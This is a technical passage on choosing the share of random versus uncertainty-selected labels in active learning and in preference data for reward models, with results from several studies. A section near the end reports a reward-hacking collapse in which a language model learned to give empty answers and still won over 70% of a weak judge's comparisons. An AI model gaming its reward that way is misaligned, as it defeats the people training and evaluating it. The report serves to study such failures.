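It seems natural to start with random labels and use fewer of them as the model improves. The simplest version is a burn-in, which sets α = 1 at first and then lowers it. Random labels also help more early in training, as in Dasgupta and Hsu's example.

For measuring an average, though, a changing share helps only if the scores change too. Because the variance is convex in α, a constant share gives a lower variance than a varying one with the same average when the scores are fixed and each label's weight is computed from the mixture used at its own step. Suppose the team in the two-group example labels 500 items at α = 1 and then 500 at α = 0.2. The effective sample size is 686, compared with 1,342 at a constant α = 0.6. The team can avoid most of this loss by computing every weight from the overall mixture instead, but only if the early labels didn't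 affect the later scores.

A schedule that shrinks α over time can also produce fewer random labels than expected. If α is 1/√t at label number t, only about 62 of the first 1,000 labels are random. If α is 1/t, only seven or eight are. By label 1,000, a single label under the 1/√t schedule can count 32 times as much as it would under uniform sampling. A fixed minimum share, such as 0.1, prevents both problems.

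#### Learning the mix

A program can adjust the share according to how useful exploration turns out to be, instead of following a schedule. *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation* (Osugi, Kun and Scott, 2005) describes a program that chooses each item to label by exploring with probability p and otherwise picking the item nearest the decision boundary. After each exploratory label, the program compares the new model's predictions with the old model's. If they differ a lot, the label was probably informative and p should stay high, but p falls if they barely differ. The program always keeps p between 0.01 and 0.99.

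They tested this on checkerboards in which neighbouring squares have opposite labels, so a model has to find every square. The method did about as well as random sampling and boundary sampling at first, then better than both after 50 to 250 labels. On four real datasets that needed little exploration, it did about as well as boundary sampling.

The method's exploratory step picks the item farthest from everything labelled so far, so it isn't strictly a random share. This works well for finding unvisited squares, but it doesn't guarantee every item a minimum chance of selection or provide a random sample for testing. The method also has an odd update rule, which multiplies p by $\lambda e^{d}$, where d measures the change in predictions and ranged from −1 to 1 in the experiments. Taken literally with the experiments' setting of λ = 0.1, the multiplier never exceeds 0.27, so p could only fall.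 A wrong label may also change the predictions as much as an informative one, so the measure can reward noise.

Hsu and Lin (2015), in *Active Learning by Learning*, treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who has to find out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. Each "machine" here is a selection strategy, and one of them is random sampling. The steps for each label are:

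1. Pick a strategy at random, with probabilities that depend on past rewards. Every strategy keeps a fixed minimum probability.
2. Label the item that the strategy selects, and retrain the model.
3. Estimate the new model's accuracy from the items selected so far, using importance weights, and treat this as the reward.
4. Raise or lower the probability of every strategy that would have selected the same item.

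The random strategy is chosen with probability α, which is learned but kept from falling below a minimum. Because that strategy draws from the whole pool, every item always has some chance of selection, and the weights in step 3 are finite.

Hsu and Lin tested four strategies on six small datasets. No strategy was best on all six, but the bandit was usually close to the best one on each and did significantly better than a blend with fixed proportions. That is an advantage when nobody knows in advance which strategy suits the data.

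The reward is biased by overfitting, because the model trained on the same labels, and it is also noisy. If the random strategy has a minimum probability of 0.1, the standard error after 100 labels can be as high as 32 percentage points, although it will usually be lower. Differences of one or two points between strategies would therefore take a long time to detect.

Hu, Lindstrom and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Frontier of Uncertainty Space*, compared two ways of adding exploration to uncertainty sampling and found improvements on some datasets but not all.

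### From averages to trained models

The formulas for the best α apply to estimation, mostly of an average, but part of the theory extends to training. Zrnic and Candès, and Li and colleagues, cover training with importance weights for models with a convex loss, including linear and logistic regression. The ideal rule then multiplies the expected error on an item by that item's influence on the coefficient of interest. The best α can differ between coefficients, even with the same labels.

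*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* extends this work to models that learn to rank items by comparing pairs. It derives the sampling rule that minimises the total variance of all the model's parameters. This goal is closer to that of ordinary training, where no single coefficient matters by itself.

All these results assume many more labels than parameters, and they measure success by how close the parameters come to the values the whole pool would give. Neither suits a large neural network. The variance formula also leaves out how α changes the loss a network minimises when it trains without weighting the examples. An α of 0.77 may be right for measuring a network's error rate but far too high for training it.

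For training, experiments are a better guide than formulas. The finding that 10% random labels are often enough suggests starting with a small share. A team with an older labelled dataset can hide its labels and replay the selection at several values of α, repeating each run with different random draws, which takes computing time but no new labels.

### A procedure for choosing α

A team can set the share in five steps. The figures are for a budget of 1,000 labels.

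1. **Decide on the smallest region that matters.** For a 95% chance of hitting a region with a share q of the pool, the team needs about 3/q random labels, or 299 if q is 1%.
2. **Decide how precisely to measure accuracy.** An interval of plus or minus 5 points around an accuracy of 70% takes 323 random labels that stay out of training.
3. **Set the minimum share.** The same random labels can serve both purposes, so the team takes the larger number and divides by the budget, which gives α = 0.32. If the result is above 1, the budget can't meet the requirements, and the team needs more labels, a looser requirement or a targeted search.
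4. **Buy those random labels first and use them to test the scores.** If the model's mistakes don't have a higher average score than other items, the scores aren't helping to find mistakes, and the remaining labels should be random too. If they do, the team can try the tuning formula at α = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. For the confident items, it is safer to use an upper limit on the error rate than the observed rate. With no mistakes among 90 confident items, the 95% upper limit is 3.3%. In the two-group example, that changes the answer from 0 to 0.83.
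5. **Choose the share according to what the labels are for.** If the main purpose is measurement, the team uses the tuned share or the minimum from step 3, whichever is larger. If the main purpose is training, it starts at the minimum and spends the rest on uncertain items in batches. After each batch it repeats the comparison with a fallback model trained only on random labels, and it raises α if the fallback is more accurate on the held-out labels.

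## How is the mix set for reward-model data?

To build a preference pair, a team picks a prompt, has one or more language models write responses to it, and picks two of those responses for a labeller to compare. The team can pick the prompt and the responses at random or by uncertainty, so a random share of 20% could apply to the prompts, the response pairs or both.

*CoAct* (2026), for example, compares its method for collecting preference data with selection rules that work at different stages. One rule selects the prompts with the highest entropy in the language model's output, and another selects those whose two responses have the closest predicted rewards. A combined rule filters prompts by entropy, then selects among the rest by the gap in predicted reward.

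### Random prompts and random pairs

Suppose the 100,000 pairs in the running example come from 10,000 prompts with five responses each, which makes ten possible pairs per prompt. A pair's inclusion probability is then

$$P(\text{pair}) = P(\text{prompt}) \times P(\text{pair} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Drawing pairs at random doesn't help if their prompts have no chance of being selected. Suppose 5% of the prompts are medical questions, which the language model answers in nearly the same words every time, so their entropy is low. If the team takes the 1,000 prompts with the highest entropy and draws a random pair from each, it will label no medical questions. If it instead draws 200 prompts at random from the full 10,000, about ten will be medical.

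| How the team picks prompts | How it picks a pair for each prompt | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| By uncertainty | At random | Prompts with low uncertainty scores |
| At random | By uncertainty | Pairs that the reward model confidently ranks the wrong way round |
| At random | At random | Faults that all the available responses share |

For the random share, the team should therefore draw a prompt first and then two of its responses. Drawing from one list of all pairs gives the same result only if every prompt has the same number of responses. A prompt with ten responses has 45 possible pairs and a prompt with four has six, so the first would be over seven times as likely to be drawn.

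The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores each prompt by having the language model write five responses, predicting the outcome of every pairing with a reward model, and measuring how much the predictions vary. A question about whether the model is an AI assistant scores low because the responses are all alike. But a prompt that gets the same dangerous answer every time would also score low. Even if a random draw picked that prompt, the labeller would see two equally dangerous answers, and the choice between them would teach the reward model very little. The team would need a response from a different model or a person.

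### Why the pool needs refreshing

The language model changes as it trains on the reward model's scores, so its responses drift away from those in the original pool. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. The results were poor when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training and none later. In Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. The reward model had learned only part of what people wanted. In their main method, they kept collecting comparisons throughout training, at a rate that fell over time.

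Uncertainty scores also go out of date. Guo and colleagues prove an upper limit on how strongly a prompt can affect training. The limit is based on the prompt's preference variance when the team scored it, plus several error terms. One error term is six times the total variation distance between pairs of responses from the old model and pairs from the current one. (This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.) Preference variance can't exceed 0.25, so the limit is uninformative once the distance reaches about 0.04. In their experiments the old scores still picked out useful prompts, so the theory probably overstates the problem, but rescoring the pool every round is a sensible precaution.

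A random sample represents only the pool it came from, so the team also has to draw some new random pairs each round to measure how well the reward model does on current responses.

### Close pairs on which labellers disagree

A near-tie may have high entropy only because labellers are split on it, in which case its label improves the reward model very little. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, suggest that this is why uncertainty sampling didn't help in their experiments on summaries. Disagreement between labellers varied a lot from pair to pair, and was often large enough to obscure the uncertainty that more data could remove. Near-ties are also the items on which active learning can save the fewest labels, according to the lower bound on noisy labels.

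A better score compares several reward models. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use a rule called InfoGain. Let $p_m$ be the probability that model m gives to the first response winning, $\bar p$ the average over M models, and H the entropy. The expected information from a label is

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

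The first term is the total uncertainty. The second is the part that would remain even if one of the models were exactly right. The table shows the calculation for two models.

| Predictions of the two models | Entropy of the average, in bits | Variance of the predictions | Information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
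| 0.8 and 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy can't distinguish between the top three pairs. Variance, the usual measure of ensemble disagreement, can distinguish between them, but it gives a low score to the pair at 0.8 and 1.0, even though labeling that pair would be about as informative as labeling the pair at 0.3 and 0.7. The last pair wouldn't be selected by any of the three scores, so if both models are confidently wrong about it, only a random draw is likely to find the mistake.

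### Early tests against random selection

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different resample of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the models' predictions varied most. They tested this rule by repeating the training with random pairs, using 700 computer-generated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. They call the rule a crude approximation and report that it made performance worse on some tasks. Gleave and Irving count it as helping on about three quarters of the tasks.

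The size of the starting set also matters. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tested ensemble disagreement on a simulated running robot, starting with 50 comparisons and adding ten each round. Disagreement beat random selection with every starting set, but by less with 25 or 100 initial comparisons than with 50. The paper's explanation is that 25 were too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 were enough to train a good reward model without further selection.

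Gleave and Irving ran the test on language data, training a reward model with 417 million parameters on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The pool had 92,858 comparisons, and each method was allowed 4,096 labels. For each label, the program drew 16 pairs at random and kept the one with the highest score. They tried plain uncertainty, ensemble variance and Thompson sampling, which follows a randomly picked member of the ensemble. Over five runs, none produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection.

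Although the 16 candidates are drawn at random, the most uncertain of them comes from the less uncertain half of the pool only once in 65,536 draws, so this step is not equivalent to selecting a share of the items at random.

To find out why selection hadn't helped, Gleave and Irving trained one model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth, so that they could measure an ensemble's error on every pair. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. They suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar because all started from the same pre-trained language model. They also note that choosing among existing pairs may understate the benefit of selection, because a program that writes new summaries to compare could produce more informative pairs.

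### Random selection with current language models

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used online DPO, in which the model writes new responses as it trains, so the pool is always fresh. They trained four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples for each of three goals (harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions). Other AI models judged the responses to supply the labels.

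The random method drew random pairs of responses. The active method took the prompts with the most uncertain outputs, measured by entropy, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward rather than near-ties. Oh and colleagues credit this approach to a 2024 paper by Muldrew and colleagues. *CoAct* credits the same paper for a rule that picks the smallest gaps, so two studies of "active preference learning" may test opposite rules.

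Active selection brought no consistent gain. The table gives the results for harmlessness with GPT-5-mini as the judge, averaged over three runs. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the model's response after this training to its response before. The last two columns give the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

| Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
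|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.06 points | +1.18 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 points | +0.71 points |
| Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.33 points | +0.79 points |

Random selection had the higher win rate with all three models, but active selection did slightly better on the benchmarks. With Skywork, a strong open reward model, as the judge, the win rates differed by less than five points in either direction.

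Active selection also took 20.2 times as long as random selection, at 180.93 seconds rather than 8.95 for each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model. If an AI model labels the pairs, active selection may cost more than it saves. If people label them, the extra three minutes on one graphics processor are probably cheaper than a single human comparison, which Gleave and Irving assume takes five minutes. In that case, the fact that active selection didn't improve the results is a better argument against it.

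*LEMUR* (2026), which trains simulated agents on the preferences of several teachers, supports the same conclusion. Picking the most uncertain pairs from ten times as many candidates gave a modest gain, but uniform sampling alone achieved most of the possible reward. The amount of behaviour shown in each comparison mattered much more than which pairs people compared.

### Studies that found gains

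Zhao and Jun compute a confidence interval for each pair's gap in reward and pick the pair whose interval reaches furthest past zero. Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 0.1, give or take 0.05, and another has a gap of 1, give or take 1.5. Plain uncertainty sampling would choose the first pair, although its order is already settled, while Zhao and Jun's rule would choose the second, whose order is still uncertain.

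They kept a Gemma 2 language model fixed and trained only a linear reward model on top of it, using Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They collected 50 labels per round and averaged the results over 50 runs. The reward model predicted held-out choices better when their rule selected the training data than when random selection, plain uncertainty sampling or any of three other methods did. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first but eventually came close.

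A test on artificial data shows how uncertainty sampling can fail with preference pairs. Of 100 pairs, 40 were near-ties that varied along a single direction, and 60 were easy pairs that varied in many directions. Uncertainty sampling used its labels on the near-ties, so the labels gave little information about the easy pairs. It did significantly worse than every other method, including random selection.

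The largest gains come from a study that selects only responses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had a pool of 30 language models answer every prompt, then picked one pair of responses per prompt for an AI judge to compare, so every prompt got a label. For each selection rule, it trained a reward model on the chosen pairs and, separately, fine-tuned a language model on them with DPO. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on a 100-point scale.

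| How the rule picks a pair | Fine-tuned language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Highest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Likely best response against likely worst (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.8 points in the first column and 2 points in the second as significant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs was worse than random selection for fine-tuning and no better for the reward model. The successful rules select pairs with a large gap between the two answers, which give a clearer signal than pairs of similar answers. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 random ones. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 comparisons.

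Large quality gaps aren't enough by themselves, though. A rule that always paired a small Qwen model with a large one gained 13.7 points in fine-tuning but only 10.0 for the reward model, far behind random selection. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that variety matters more for a reward model than large quality gaps. This supports using a random share, although they didn't test one.

Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 comparisons per task and computer-generated labels. InfoGain was the only selection rule they tried that matched or beat random selection with all five. Agents trained on the actively learned reward models performed about equally well across the five methods. When the labels came from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted them well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to people having different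 preferences.

Guo and colleagues also report gains, from choosing prompts with high preference variance. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the half of a dataset with the highest variance, its win rate on a benchmark that corrects for response length was 36.2%, compared with 34.9% for a random half. On a second dataset, the win rates were 36.2% and 33.6%. With human labels, training on the top tenth of the prompts gave 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. That comparison doesn't include a random tenth of the prompts, so part of the gain may come from training on less data.

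### What separates the two groups

| Study | Model that learns | Source of the pairs | Active selection compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Fine-tuned language model | Existing summaries | No significant difference |
| Oh and colleagues | Fine-tuned language models | The model in training | No consistent gain |
| Zhao and Jun | Linear model on a fixed network | Existing dialogues | Better |
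| Zhou and Biyik | Small neural network | Simulated robots and mazes | Equal or better with InfoGain |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Fine-tuned language model | 30 language models | Better when seeking large gaps |

Two of the studies that reported gains trained small models, whose uncertainty is relatively easy to estimate. The weak correlation that Gleave and Irving found suggests that estimating uncertainty is much harder for a fine-tuned language model.

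This doesn't explain why Oh and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues got different results, since both fine-tuned language models and looked for pairs with a large gap. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models learn so much in pre-training that almost any pairs will do, but Melikidze and colleagues started from a capable model with 8 billion parameters and still found large gains. The pool of responses is a more likely explanation. Thirty models of very different sizes produce some excellent answers and some poor ones, so choosing pairs well can help more than it can when the responses come from a single model and are more alike. No study here tested this directly by running the same rule on both kinds of pool.

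The five studies compared pure strategies and none tested a mixture of random and uncertain pairs, so they can't show whether a random share of 10%, 20% or 50% would have been better than either extreme. For now, a team has to take a starting value from the experiments on other kinds of data and adjust it based on its own results.

### A case where random selection did worse

Random selection was sometimes riskier than active selection in Oh and colleagues' experiments. When they trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, with a safety reward model called Beaver as the judge, the model's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 points with random pairs (standard deviation 15.90) and rose by an average of 0.06 points with active selection (standard deviation 0.36). The results for random pairs are consistent with one of three runs losing around 30 points while the other two barely changed.

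With the weaker DeBERTa judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 12.35 points with random pairs and 0.39 with active selection. Llama-3.2-3B lost 11.54 and 0.88, respectively. None of the nine active runs in these three settings collapsed. If each run had a one-in-three chance of collapsing, all nine would avoid it only about 3% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because these settings were singled out after all the results were known.

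The collapsed models had learned to get high win rates from the judge without answering. In one run of Gemma-2B with the Beaver judge, the average response length fell from 206 characters to zero. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%.

Bad labels probably caused these failures. With the Skywork and GPT-5-mini judges, random selection didn't cause a collapse in any of the three models. A random sample accurately reflects the labeller's preferences, including any preference for empty answers. Oh and colleagues think the active method's filtering prevented the collapses, and a weak judge may be right more often on pairs with a large gap. A random share protects against a bad selection rule but not against a bad judge, and it may expose the model to more of the judge's mistakes.

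### What laboratories have published

None of the works discussed here gives the random share that a laboratory uses when it collects preference data for a commercial model. The closest documented case is a system for detecting harmful text, which labels single texts instead of pairs. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how OpenAI chose training data for its moderation model. They first scored a large random sample of real usage, then picked texts for labelling in three parallel streams:

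- random texts, to keep part of the data representative of real use
- random draws from texts that score above a threshold, which are likely to be harmful
- texts with a score close to 0.5, about which the model is least sure.

They describe the random stream only as "some fraction" of the data, and they changed the mix over time as usage and priorities changed.

The high-scoring stream covers cases that random sampling would rarely find. Only 0.04% of the sampled prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so ten thousand random labels would include about four prompts involving self-harm and two containing hateful threats. Active selection found up to 22 times as many harmful texts as random sampling.

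The same stream can catch harmless texts that the model confidently classifies as harmful. An early version of the model classified the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Uncertainty sampling would miss that error, but a draw from the high-scoring texts could find it. Only the random stream has much chance of finding the opposite error, a harmful text that the model confidently classifies as safe.

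After combining the streams, Markov and colleagues grouped the selected texts by certain shared metadata and weighted each group by the square root of its size. A group 100 times as large as another got only ten times the weight. This adds variety, but if the reweighting also applies to the random stream, those texts are no longer a uniform sample. A team that copies the design should set aside its test labels before this step or record the weights.

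### A plan for 10,000 comparisons

Nobody has tested the following illustrative plan as a whole. Of 10,000 comparisons, 8,000 are on pairs chosen for their uncertainty and 2,000 are on random pairs, so α = 0.2. Of the random pairs, 500 are kept out of training. If each comparison takes five minutes, the labelling would take one person about five months of full-time work.

| Stage | Random pairs for training | Random pairs held out | Uncertain pairs |
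|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 700 | 100 | 0 |
| Each of four rounds | 200 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Total | 1,500 | 500 | 8,000 |

Before every round, the team generates new responses with the current language model and rescores the pool. To draw each random pair, it picks a prompt from all the prompts and then two of that prompt's responses. It selects the uncertain pairs by information gain or ensemble disagreement instead of entropy, and takes at most one pair per prompt to avoid near-copies. It also keeps all pairs from a held-out prompt out of training, since two pairs with the same prompt may share a response.

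With 500 held-out pairs, the team can measure an accuracy of 70% to within about 4 points, but that accuracy is an average over five versions of the language model. The latest version has only 100 of those pairs, so its accuracy is known to within about 9 points. If the final model matters most, the team could save all 500 pairs for it, but would then have no held-out pairs to guide the earlier rounds.

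A random sample of 2,000 prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one from any given group that makes up 0.15% of the pool. For a group as rare as the self-harm prompts in OpenAI's data, the chance is only 55%, so the team should also search specifically for the rare cases it cares about.

To decide whether to change α, the team can train two reward models on equal numbers of labels. Both use the 700 random pairs from the start. One adds the 800 random training pairs from the later rounds, and the other adds 800 of the uncertain pairs, 200 from each round. If the two models disagree on 15% of the held-out pairs, a difference in accuracy of more than about 3.4 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The team can run a smaller version of this test after the second round, when it has 300 held-out pairs and still has 4,600 comparisons to buy.

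If the random pairs produce the better model, the team should raise α, perhaps to 0.5. If a model trained on the 1,500 random pairs alone also beats one trained on all 9,500 training pairs, the team should choose all the remaining pairs at random. If the uncertain pairs produce a clearly better model, α can fall to 0.1 in the next purchase of 10,000, which still leaves 500 random pairs for testing and 500 for training. If the test shows no clear difference, a team that pays people to label can keep α at 0.2. A team with AI labellers might as well choose every pair at random and save the computing time.

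Confident mistakes are a separate reason to raise the share of random pairs. If the team scores each round's 300 random pairs before adding any to the training data, it can repeat the earlier check on confident predictions with 1,200 pairs instead of 200. It should do this before lowering α, even if the uncertain pairs did better in the other comparison.

If the benchmark score falls while the reward rises, the labels are the likely cause, as with Gemma-2B. The team should then have people check a sample of the labels before changing α.
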